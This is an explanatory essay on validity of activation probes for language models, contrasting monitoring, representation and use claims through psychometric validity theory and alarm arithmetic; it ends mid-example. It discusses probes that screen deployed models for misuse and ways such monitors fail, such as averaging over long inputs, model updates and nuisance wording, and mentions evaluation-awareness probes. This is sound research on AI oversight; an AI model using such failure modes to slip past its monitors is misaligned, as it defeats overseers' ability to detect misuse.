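# Monitoring versus understanding as standards of validity for probes of model internals

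## What a probe is, and the claims made from its score

A probe is a small model that predicts a property from the internal activations of another, usually much larger, model. Activations are the lists of numbers that a neural network computes at each layer while it processes an input. The property can be anything with labelled examples, such as the tense of a sentence, the presence of a lion in a photograph, or a user's attempt to get help with a cyberattack. Researchers use probes to study what a model has learnt and how it arrives at its answers. AI companies use them to screen their language models' traffic for misuse.

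Operators who monitor models and researchers who try to understand them usually report the same kind of result, a measure of how well the probe's score separates labelled cases, but they draw different conclusions from it. An operator concludes that the score rises when something harmful is happening, while a researcher may conclude that the model has an internal notion of harm and acts on it. Psychologists who design tests use "validity" for the question of what someone can justifiably conclude from a score, and these two conclusions about probes need different evidence.

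### How a linear probe works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers for it from the previous layer's lists for that token and earlier ones. In a large model, each list has several thousand entries, which a person can't interpret by looking at them. Training a probe tests whether some property can still be predicted from these numbers.

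McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to pick out high-stakes conversations. By this they mean conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences in the world, as when a user asks a chatbot for medical or investment advice. The activations came from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers. The work went in four steps:

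1. The team had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, write sample conversations and rate the stakes of each from 1 to 10. They threw out the middling ratings (4 to 7) and those that GPT-4o gave with low confidence, and labelled the rest high or low.
2. They ran each conversation through Llama and took the activations at layer 31. Llama itself stayed frozen, which means that nothing in the procedure changed its weights.
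3. They fitted the probe to these activations and labels.
4. They tested the probe on held-out data, meaning cases that had played no part in the fitting. These came from six existing datasets, among them medical transcripts and records of tool use, again with labels from GPT-4o.

The simplest probe is linear. It has one weight for each entry of the activation, and its score is

s = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each entry of h by its weight and add up the products. With three entries instead of thousands, h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.2 give s = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.9.

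Fitting the probe means choosing w and b. The usual method converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and treats it as the probability that the conversation is high-stakes. Each high-stakes example adds a penalty of −log σ(s), and each low-stakes example adds −log(1 − σ(s)). The method adjusts w and b to make the total penalty small. The penalty is large for a score far on the wrong side of zero and almost nothing for one far on the right side.

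A conversation has many tokens, each with its own activation. A linear probe can take the average of these activations as h, which gives the same score as scoring every token and averaging the results. McKenzie and colleagues also tried probes that learn to weight some tokens more than others, and these did slightly better. Expressive probes can compute complicated functions of the activations, so some of the computation behind their scores may happen in the probe rather than in the model.

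Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Many researchers expect linear probes to work because they accept the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many features that fit this idea, such as the sentiment of a film review. It also lists some that do not, such as the days of the week, which two of the language models it covers represent as a circle.

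### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose that a probe has scored ten held-out conversations, five of them high-stakes. The cases and scores are invented.

| Conversation | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin dose after a missed meal | high | 3.2 |
| Food delivery collected through an emergency exit | low | 2.6 |
| Smell of gas in a rented flat | high | 2.1 |
| Moving a whole pension into one share | high | 1.4 |
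| Two medicines for an elderly parent | high | 0.7 |
| Returning a faulty kettle | low | 0.3 |
| Wording of a birthday invitation | low | −0.4 |
| Plan to launder money, told as a joke | high | −0.9 |
| Choice of restaurant | low | −1.5 |
| Crossword clue | low | −2.2 |

To turn the score into an alarm, an operator sets a threshold and flags every conversation that scores above it. The true-positive rate is the share of high-stakes conversations above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of low-stakes conversations above it. A threshold of 0 gives a true-positive rate of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 40 per cent. Raising the threshold to 1 lowers the rates to 60 and 20 per cent. To avoid even the false alarm about the emergency exit, the operator has to raise the threshold to 2.6, and the probe then catches only the insulin question.

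AUROC is a summary of the ranking that does not depend on any one threshold. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It is also the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

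Here S⁺ is the score of a random high-stakes conversation and S⁻ that of a random low-stakes one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The table's five high-stakes and five low-stakes conversations form 25 pairs. The insulin question outranks all five low-stakes conversations, the next three high-stakes conversations outrank four each, and the money-laundering plan outranks two. That makes 19 pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 0.76. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, did the same count for one reader who rated the brain scans of 109 patients on a five-point scale from normal to abnormal. The AUROC was 0.893, so the reader rated the abnormal scan above the normal one in about 89 per cent of pairs, again counting ties as half.

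Operators deploy a score with a threshold, as Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A probe's performance at that threshold can look very different from its AUROC. For example, McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 on their test datasets, but their best probe detected only 43 per cent of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

### Three claims from the same AUROC

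A good AUROC on held-out data establishes decodability: this kind of probe can predict this property, as labelled, from these activations. People often go on to claim more. For the high-stakes probe the further claims would be:

- The probe's score flags high-stakes conversations reliably enough for an operator to act on it. This is a monitoring claim.
- Llama's activations encode how much is at stake, and not only something correlated with it. This is a representation claim.
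- Llama's later computation, and so its answer, depends on the information that the probe reads. This is a use claim.

Representation claims and use claims together serve the purpose of understanding the model. Any one of the three claims can be false while the other two are true.

The monitoring claim could fail on long inputs even if Llama does encode stakes and answers more carefully because of it. Suppose users paste in whole documents. If 50 tokens in a document of 5,000 score 4 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.95, which is below a threshold of 0, so there is no alarm. The information is present in those 50 activations, and the model may well depend on it, but the average doesn't reveal it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short inputs generalise poorly to long ones, and one of their remedies uses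 the highest token score instead of an average. Updating the model could also make the monitor fail. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes activation monitors as tied to one checkpoint, a saved version of a model. A later version might still encode stakes, but along a direction that the old weights w no longer match.

The representation claim could fail because of vocabulary. If w picks out urgent and medical words, the alarm would still work on a health service's traffic, where such words go together with high stakes. Llama may also answer more cautiously when these words occur, in which case its later computation depends on what the probe detects. But the probe would be detecting word choice rather than stakes. McKenzie and colleagues found some evidence of this in their own probe. It classified a question about taking a food delivery order through emergency exit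 doors as high-stakes, and reversed the classification when they removed the word "emergency". One misfire does not prove that the probe detects only words, but it shows that words can change the score when the stakes stay the same. The prompt's layout can cause a similar problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a study of probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, warns that their accuracy may reflect the format of benchmark questions.

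The labels also complicate the representation claim. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may simply have learnt GPT-4o's particular idea of high stakes, and answer that human annotators largely agreed with it. That is a fair defence of the labels, but it leaves open whether Llama's activations are organised around the same idea. A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on whether its labels match the way the model encodes the feature. In a case that Lee and colleagues retell, researchers trained linear probes on a model of the board game Othello to tell white pieces from black, and accuracy was only 62 to 75 per cent. When they changed the labels to "my piece" and "your piece", it rose to 99 per cent, because the model had encoded the board in terms of whose turn it was. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model,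 layer, definition of the feature and dataset.

The use claim can fail on its own, even when nothing is wrong with the probe. Llama could encode stakes at layer 31, and the alarm could work well, while the later layers that produce the answer don't use that information. The model would then answer the insulin question in the same way if the information were missing. A probe's accuracy cannot rule this out, because the probe and the later layers read the same activations separately. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of what language models' numerical reports about themselves measure, treats this as a known limitation of probes. A direct test requires an intervention, an experiment that changes the activations and measures the effect on the model's behaviour.

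### From diagnostic to alarm

The three claims have become confused with one another partly because of how probing developed. Probing began as a way to study models. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the field, Belinkov (2021) traces it to 2015 work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties of words from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model.

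A year later Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to networks that recognise images. They put a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), on each of many layers and kept it from influencing the network. This classifier is the linear probe above extended to many categories. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last layer probed.

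Alain and Bengio used probes to measure how easily a linear classifier can extract information from a layer. They were clear that this differs from how much information the layer contains, since a deeper layer cannot contain more information about a picture than the picture itself. They compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of the raw file. Both contain the information needed to identify the lion, but a person could do so quickly only from the photograph. They also probed a small network for handwritten digits before training it. Its random layers cut the probes' error from 8 per cent to 2, so a probe can do well on a network that has learnt nothing.

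Alain and Bengio described probing as a way to find out whether a part of the model contains any information about a given factor. Other researchers drew stronger conclusions from a good result. According to Belinkov, some took it as a sign of the quality of the representation, some as a sign that the information was easy to extract, and some as an account of how the model does its task. Early work largely assumed that the model uses the information the probe finds.

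Interest in using probes as alarms came later, and cost was a major reason for it. Having a second language model read every conversation is expensive, whereas a probe adds very little cost because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in Gemini, Google's main language model. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic described a similar arrangement for its model Claude Opus 5, in which a probe screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and passes what it flags to a larger classifier.

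The older purpose still influences how people describe these alarms. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, an earlier post about the method, presents a linear probe as a first screen that takes little compute, which is a monitoring claim. It also says that the activations reflect something like "this seems harmful", and compares the signal to gut intuitions, which is a representation claim. The post reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on harmless queries during a month of deployment, and one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts by testers to break the defences. These are good results for an alarm, but they describe the combined system of probe and classifier. They could have been the same if the probe were detecting something that reliably accompanies harm, and they don't show what Claude does with the signal. For any probe, we therefore need to ask which claim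 each piece of evidence supports.

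## Validity in psychological testing, and how it applies to probes

Psychologists had to separate similar claims about their tests long before anyone trained a probe. A test score may predict job performance, and it may also measure an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. Evidence that a score predicts performance is not necessarily evidence that it measures the attribute, and the theory of validity developed out of disputes over this difference.

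The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw when they use test scores for a given purpose. Under this definition, validity is a property of the conclusion and not of the test, so people can draw both valid and invalid conclusions from the same test. Bandalos (2018) notes in *Validity*, a textbook chapter, that not every specialist accepts this definition.

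### The criterion view

In the 1940s many psychologists judged a test by its correlation with a criterion, an outcome or label established independently of the test score. The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates" (quoted in Bandalos). The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 when two measures have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together in a straight line.

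*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the usual study of criterion validity. An investigator gives people the test, obtains the criterion for the same people and computes the correlation. If the criterion comes later, as school grades do after an entrance test, the study measures predictive validity. If both come at about the same time, as when the criterion is a psychiatrist's current diagnosis, it measures concurrent validity. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks may still use a block test, because the score predicts something the employer does care about.

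The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) shows how far psychologists took this approach. Hathaway and McKinley, who began publishing the questionnaire's scales in 1940, kept items because patients with a given diagnosis answered them differently from people without one. If patients with some diagnosis agree more often with a statement about sleeping badly, the item belongs on the scale whether or not those patients do sleep badly. Meehl defended this method in 1945. According to the University of Minnesota's history of the MMPI (2022), he argued that an answer is itself a piece of verbal behaviour, and that researchers can find out empirically what it is associated with outside the test.

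Training a probe is similar. It adjusts the weights to whatever in the activations separates the two sets of labels. This can be reasonable for someone who only wants an alarm, provided that the criterion is good.

Bandalos recounts a warning from Jenkins, a psychologist who helped the US Navy choose combat pilots during the Second World War. Jenkins wrote in 1946 that investigators may accept a convenient measure and find out later that it reflects only a minor part of the performance they cared about. Flying skill was easy to score objectively, but judgement and emotional adjustment were not, although they were arguably just as important. Probe developers face the same temptation, because they can easily collect thousands of cases labelled by a language model, while collecting a few hundred real incidents is difficult.

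### Constructs and the predictions around them

Many attributes have no adequate criterion, and Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validity for these cases. They used "construct" to mean an attribute that a psychologist postulates and assumes to be reflected in test performance. A test has construct validity to the extent that evidence and theory support reading its score as a measure of that attribute.

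They explain the idea with an imaginary test X. Students' scores on it correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. As a prediction of sweating, this needs no further interpretation. But if a psychologist says that test X measures proneness to anxiety, a colleague can answer that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat on hearing that they had failed. Cronbach and Meehl then suppose that further studies produce these results:

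- Scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is.
- They correlate 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the student's thinking.
- They correlate 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire.
- Average scores are highest in patients with an anxiety state, lower in depressed patients, lower again in people without a diagnosis, and lowest in people diagnosed as psychopathic.
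- They have almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values.

The last result makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The others support anxiety, but only because a theory of anxiety predicts them. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a set of laws that connect constructs with one another and with observable things. The laws may be rough and statistical, but some must lead to observable predictions, and researchers must state the laws clearly enough for others to accept or reject them.

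The claim that Llama's activations encode how much is at stake in a conversation would need a network of this kind. It might include the predictions that the high-stakes probe's score rises when only the amount of money at risk increases, that the score does not change when someone adds alarming words to a trivial request, and that a very different method of examining the model ranks conversations in the same order. An AUROC on held-out conversations tests only one part of the network.

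Successful predictions of varied kinds support a test's validity more than many similar ones. The MMPI's Pd ("psychopathic deviate") scale came from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and pupils who later dropped out of high school. Cronbach and Meehl point out that no sensible criterion covers both the hunters and the actors, yet clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted both results. By the same reasoning, success on a tenth set of medical conversations adds little evidence that a probe measures stakes, while success on conversations about bridge repairs or child custody would add more.

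A failed prediction is harder to interpret. Suppose that an experimenter changes a drug dose in a prompt from harmless to lethal and the probe's score hardly moves. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible readings of such a result, which for this case would be:

1. The probe does not measure stakes.
2. The theory is wrong. For example, Llama may represent stakes by topic, and treat all questions about drug doses alike.
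3. The experiment was faulty, perhaps because the model does not know which dose is lethal.

Researchers may revise the theory and keep the probe, but they need new data to test the revision. Otherwise they could defend any probe by redefining "stakes" to fit its scores.

The criterion can also turn out to be worse than the test. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved more regular than touch, and physicists found a theory that explained why. Nobody now rejects a thermometer reading because an object feels colder. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with the Othello probes described earlier. When the probes had poor accuracy, researchers replaced the labels instead of concluding that the model did not represent the board.

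Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could express construct validity, but they showed how to use correlations to set limits on it. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that a linear relation with the other accounts for. Their example is a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If the scores correlate 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16 per cent of their reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. If they also correlate 0.60 with performance on a practical problem that calls for invention, then 0.60² = 36 per cent is a tentative lower limit on the share that creativity accounts for. That share would then be between 36 and 84 per cent.

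The same calculation works for a probe and a property such as prompt length, but only if length and the target are independent in the data. If high-stakes prompts are longer, a good probe's scores should correlate somewhat with length.

The criterion view asks for very little theory by comparison, and the psychologist Jane Loevinger attacked it for that in 1957. According to Bandalos, she compared criterion validation to learning to boil an egg by trial and error, and construct validation to learning the chemistry of proteins. Trial and error may satisfy a cook, but one who knows only the rule "four minutes" cannot predict that it will fail on a high mountain, where water boils at a lower temperature. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about counsellors, who often have to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has measured the test's correlation with anything. An operator whose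 users start to behave in a new way is in the same position, so construct evidence can matter even to someone who only wants an alarm.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

A score that measures an attribute should agree with other measures of that attribute and should not track different attributes. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called the first property convergent validity and the second discriminant validity. They required both, so a test can fail because it correlates too highly with a test of something else.

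Their reason was that every score depends on both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires may correlate because the attributes they measure are related, or because some people tend to tick "agree" whatever the question. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator must measure at least two traits, each by the same two or more methods, and correlate every trait-method combination with every other. The resulting table is called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

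One of Campbell and Fiske's examples comes from a study by Mayo, who used peer ratings and objective measures to assess both intelligence and effort in 166 people.

| | Rated intelligence | Rated effort | Objective intelligence | Objective effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated intelligence | (0.85) | | | |
| Rated effort | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Objective intelligence | 0.46 | 0.29 | – | |
| Objective effort | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – |

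The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with a repetition of itself. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements.

1. Different measures of the same trait should correlate well above zero. Rated and objective intelligence correlate 0.46, and rated and objective effort 0.40, so the ratings pass.
2. Each of these values should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. The ratings fail, because rated intelligence correlates 0.46 with objective effort.
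3. Each should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The ratings fail again, since the two of them correlate 0.66 with each other, while the objective measures correlate only 0.10.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of relations whatever the method. With only two traits there is no pattern to compare.

The intelligence ratings followed effort just as closely as they followed objective intelligence, so the 0.46 between rated and objective intelligence would be misleading if taken alone as a sign that the ratings worked fairly well. Mayo was studying the halo effect, in which a good general impression of a person raises every rating of them, and the 0.66 fits that explanation. Campbell and Fiske called the picture in most published matrices "rather sorry", with methods contributing more variation than traits. They warned that a single good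 correlation is deceptive without the rest of its matrix.

A probe for stakes could have the same weakness. Suppose its score correlated 0.6 with people's ratings of the stakes and 0.6 with their ratings of how urgent the wording is. It would have convergent evidence but no discriminant evidence. Urgent wording is then a nuisance, meaning an attribute distinct from the target that may correlate with it in the data. Discriminant evidence is also never complete because, as Campbell and Fiske say, an investigator can show that a measure of trait A differs from measures of B and C, but not that it differs from everything else.

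Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, which runs from agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait (reliability) to agreement between very different ways (validity). GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test cases for the high-stakes probe, so the probe's AUROC is closer to the reliability end than an AUROC measured against independent human ratings would be. The human annotators broadly agreed with GPT-4o, which moves the probe's AUROC some way back towards validity.

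Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating measures, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result.

### Messick's unified view and Kane's arguments

By the 1980s psychologists usually listed three kinds of validity: content, criterion and construct. Content validity meant that a test's questions were a fair sample of its subject. Some researchers worked through the whole list for every test, whatever its purpose. In 1995 Messick argued against this division in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He counted correlations with a criterion and the choice of questions as evidence for construct validity, because both help to establish what a score means.

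He names two ways a score can fail. The assessment may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation. Or it may be too broad, so that something other than the construct affects the scores, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a history exam with difficult wording gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves.

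Whether the influence of reading skill on a history exam score is a flaw depends on what people conclude from the score. If the exam is only meant to predict success on a course that also demands a lot of reading, Messick would count reading skill as relevant. If teachers treat the score as a measure of historical knowledge, reading skill is a contaminant. Similarly, a stakes probe's response to medical words can be relevant to a monitoring claim that the probe predicts which conversations are high-stakes, but it is a contaminant for a representation claim that the probe measures how the model represents stakes.

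Although he treats validity as one concept, Messick distinguishes six aspects of it. The examples for a stakes probe are additions to his list.

- The content aspect concerns whether the cases cover the construct in a representative way. A training set with medical and legal conversations but no engineering would leave out part of it.
- The substantive aspect concerns whether the processes that the theory assumes really produce the responses. The activations might differ because the model has assessed the consequences, or only because it has recognised the topic.
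- The structural aspect concerns whether the scoring fits the way the construct is organised. An average over all tokens suits a property spread through the whole text better than one that appears in a single sentence.
- The generalisability aspect concerns whether the score means the same across groups, settings and tasks, such as other languages.
- The external aspect covers convergent and discriminant evidence, as well as relations with criteria.
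- The consequential aspect covers the values implied by an interpretation and the actual and potential effects of using the score.

The consequential aspect was the controversial one. Messick held that a harmful effect counts against the validity of a use only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement, such as underrepresentation or irrelevant variance. Suppose a monitor for high-stakes conversations flags nurses more often than other users, and each flag delays the answer. If nurses really do have more high-stakes conversations, the delay is a policy problem, and the operator may decide to change what happens after a flag. If medical words raise the score whatever the stakes, the delay is also evidence against the measurement.

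Messick objected to treating "consequential validity" as a separate kind of validity, because he thought the effects of a test are part of what its scores mean. A separate name is still convenient for probes. It covers how the effects of using a score bear on whether that use is justified, and an operator can study these effects without settling what the model represents.

Michael Kane's 1992 approach starts from the intended interpretation and use of a test score. Whoever proposes them lays out the argument from score to decision, including its assumptions, and then gathers evidence for each assumption that needs it. Messick describes Kane's example of a test that places students in either calculus or remedial algebra, for which Kane examined seven assumptions. Such an argument has to assume, for instance, that calculus requires the algebra in the test, and that weak students gain more from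 the remedial course than from going straight into calculus. If weak students don't gain more from it, placing them by score is hard to defend, however accurately the test measures algebra.

Messick thought the method helpful but warned that an argument can leave out an assumption nobody has noticed. He found such an assumption in the scoring in Kane's example. A total score lets a student make up for poor performance in some algebra skills with good performance in others, and Kane had not asked whether that was appropriate. Averaging a probe's token scores over a long document has the same defect, because harmless tokens offset alarming ones.

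Kane's approach gives two different arguments for the high-stakes probe, both starting from the same score. To justify an alarm, an operator must show that the labels match the events that matter, that the test conversations resemble real traffic, that the error rates at the chosen threshold are tolerable, and that responding to an alarm does more good than harm. To show that Llama encodes stakes, a researcher must rule out nuisance variables that could explain the score and find agreement with other methods. The researcher does not need a threshold or test conversations that resemble any company's traffic.

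### Objections from Borsboom and others

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden rejected much of this development in *The concept of validity* (2004). They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They argue that validity theory had concentrated on meaning, correlation and what people can know, when it should have been concerned with what exists and what causes what. On their view, validity is a property of the test itself, and networks of predictions are at most a way of finding out whether a test has it.

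The definition is attractive because it matches what most people mean when they say a thermometer measures temperature. It also prevents the mistake of inferring what a test measures from correlations alone. If two attributes always occur together in the data, a test that responds to one of them will correlate equally well with both, even though only one causes the score.

Applying the definition to a probe requires specifying which attribute the probe is meant to measure. The stakes of a conversation exist outside the model, and differences in stakes may well cause differences in the score, which would make the probe a valid measure of a conversation's stakes. A representation claim concerns an attribute of the model, an internal encoding of stakes, and the researcher is still trying to establish whether that encoding exists. The definition also allows the score to have other causes. A probe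 that responds both to stakes and to the word "emergency" seems to satisfy it, so the amount of contamination has to be assessed separately.

Validity in this sense and use claims both require causal tests, but the tests differ. Researchers test validity by changing the attribute and observing the score, whereas they test a use claim by changing the activations and observing the model's behaviour.

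Other critics accept that validity concerns interpretations but want to exclude consequences. Messick reports their complaint that values and social effects overload the concept, and their case is reasonable. Suppose two companies run the same probe on similar traffic, and one sends flagged conversations to a reviewer while the other closes the user's account. It would be odd to say that the score measures harm better at the first company. Messick answers that values were always part of testing and that his framework only makes them explicit. For probes, it makes little difference whose definition of validity is right. An operator who closes accounts has to justify doing so under either definition, and evidence about the effects will not show what the model encodes.

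### Earlier uses in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have already borrowed these ideas, mostly to assess a system's outputs. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies them to systems that score people on attributes such as the risk of reoffending, and argues that many of the harms studied in fairness research come from a mismatch between the attribute and the data used as a proxy for it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and finds that the choice of tasks and scoring often weakened the claims based on the results.

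*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews studies that give psychological tests to language models. Some of the results show why a test that is valid for humans does not stay valid when a model takes it. In one study, models' answers to moral dilemmas often reversed when researchers renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". In another, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

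Lin's main proposal is that stronger claims should require more evidence. A researcher who uses a language model to classify text may need to show only that its answers are accurate and reliable. One who says the model is anxious also needs evidence of construct validity, and one who says it explains human anxiety needs still more. Lin is writing about the text that models produce, but the distinction between a model as a tool and a model as the object of study also applies to probes. A monitor is a tool for detecting events, while a representation claim makes the model itself the object of study.

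The closest precedent is *Case Study*, which assesses probing classifiers against a long list of validity criteria. It concludes that a linear probe without further tests establishes decodability, but not encoding or use. It includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix for probes, with linear probes for two concepts and two other methods for checking the first concept. These methods are distributed alignment search, which finds a part of the activations and tests it by intervention, and an analysis of the model's weights. Every cell is empty, because a standard study applies one method to one concept. That describes the simplest studies fairly, but is less true of careful ones. For example, McKenzie and colleagues' test with the word "emergency" provided a little discriminant evidence.

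*Case Study* also counts the lack of an intervention as a failure of internal validity, a term from the theory of experiments for whether an observed effect comes from the supposed cause. This objection is sound against a use claim but weaker against a monitoring claim, which does not imply that the model uses anything.

### The concepts applied to probes

The table matches each claim with the nearest kind of validity. The first row is the starting point for the others. The last row concerns a decision, which needs its own justification.

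| Claim | Kind of validity | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability: this kind of probe can predict the label from these activations | Criterion validity on a particular dataset | AUROC on held-out cases | Near-copies of training cases appear in the test set |
| Monitoring claim: the score flags a stated event reliably enough to act on | Criterion validity for a particular threshold and kind of traffic | Error rates against independently established events, in traffic like the operator's | Real events or real traffic differ from the test cases |
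| Representation claim: the activations encode the property itself | Construct validity | Convergent and discriminant evidence, and varied predictions that succeed | The score follows a nuisance, such as urgent wording or prompt format |
| Use claim: the model's later computation depends on the information | No exact counterpart in test theory; the nearest is the internal validity of an experiment | Interventions that change activations and measure the effect on behaviour | The information is present, but later layers do not use it |
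| The action that follows an alarm is justified | Consequential validity | Effects on users and operators, and the source of any harm | A nuisance causes false alarms that fall mainly on one group of users |

Some evidence is relevant to more than one row. If a researcher finds that a probe responds to prompt format, the representation claim is weaker, and an operator also learns that the alarm may fail when the format of the traffic changes.

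### Where the comparison with tests breaks down

Psychologists cannot directly observe a person's level of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl thought it unlikely that the constructs behind tests would be physiological, and most of the interventions they listed as evidence of validity were changes of instructions or coaching. The one drastic example was a study in which patients' scores on a maze test fell after brain surgery, while their scores on ordinary verbal tests did not.

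A researcher with access to a network can record every activation, rerun the same input with one activation altered, and compare the two outputs. Messick thought that direct study of the processes behind test responses might be the most illuminating evidence of all, and such evidence is unusually easy to get for networks. Researchers can therefore test claims about what a network uses in a way they seldom can test claims about people's minds. They still need construct validity, because even with every activation recorded, the claim that some direction in them stands for harm is an interpretation.

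Most psychological tests compare people, so a correlation of 0.5 describes differences between people. A probe instead compares different inputs to the same model, so even ten thousand conversations with Llama are evidence about only one model. The nearest psychological equivalent would be measuring one person's moods over many days, which would not support conclusions about people in general.

Probes are also built differently from psychological tests. Psychologists usually write test questions with the construct in mind, and even the MMPI could only include questions that someone had written. Training, by contrast, sets every weight of a probe to fit the labels. The probe can therefore pick up any nuisance variable that correlates with the labels, and held-out cases with the same correlation will not reveal the problem. A critic can read a questionnaire and notice that half the questions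 are about sleep, but nobody can find the equivalent flaw by looking at several thousand weights.

Probes, however, are quick to build. A researcher can train a second one on the same activations to predict the nuisance variable, or a third on randomly assigned labels, and compare the results within minutes. To make the same comparison, a psychologist would have to write new tests and recruit people to take them.

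## What a reliable alarm requires

Acting on a probe's score requires an alarm policy, which combines the score with a threshold, the unit it applies to (a message, a conversation or a whole task) and the action an alarm triggers. A monitoring claim is about such a policy, whereas AUROC describes only how the score ranks cases. An operator also needs to know how rare the event is, how the policy performs at a very low false-alarm rate, and how many chances a harmless case has to set off an alarm.

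### Base rates

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. An alarm detects 90 per cent of the harmful conversations and flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That is much better than the high-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues, which detected 43 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. In a million conversations, the alarm gives these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
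| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 112. The share of alarms that are real is the alarm's precision. If π is the share of conversations that are harmful (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When harm is rare, nearly all alarms are false, so detecting all 100 harmful conversations instead of 90 would hardly change the precision. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent, or one harmless conversation in 11,000.

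An alarm with a precision below 1 per cent can still be worth having. In this example, a flagged conversation is 89 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. If flagged conversations go to a second, more expensive monitor, that monitor has to read only 1 per cent of the traffic. If they go to a person who spends five minutes on each, reviewing the flags from a million conversations takes about 840 hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless cases.

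Test sets often contain a much higher share of positive cases than real traffic does. McKenzie and colleagues made half of the conversations in theirs high-stakes. With that balance, 43 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms mean that 98 per cent of alarms are real. If one conversation in 10,000 were high-stakes, the same rates would mean that one alarm in 234 was real. An operator can reuse detection and false-alarm rates from a balanced test set if its cases resemble the real ones, but must recalculate precision for the base rate in real traffic.

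### Equal AUROC, different alarms

Two invented probes show how much AUROC can conceal. Both have an AUROC of 0.95.

- Probe A ranks 90 per cent of harmful conversations above every harmless one and scatters the other 10 per cent at random among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.
- Probe B confuses lessons in computer security with attacks. The lessons make up 5 per cent of harmless traffic, and all of them score above every harmful conversation. Everything else harmless scores below. A random harmful conversation therefore outranks a random harmless one 95 per cent of the time.

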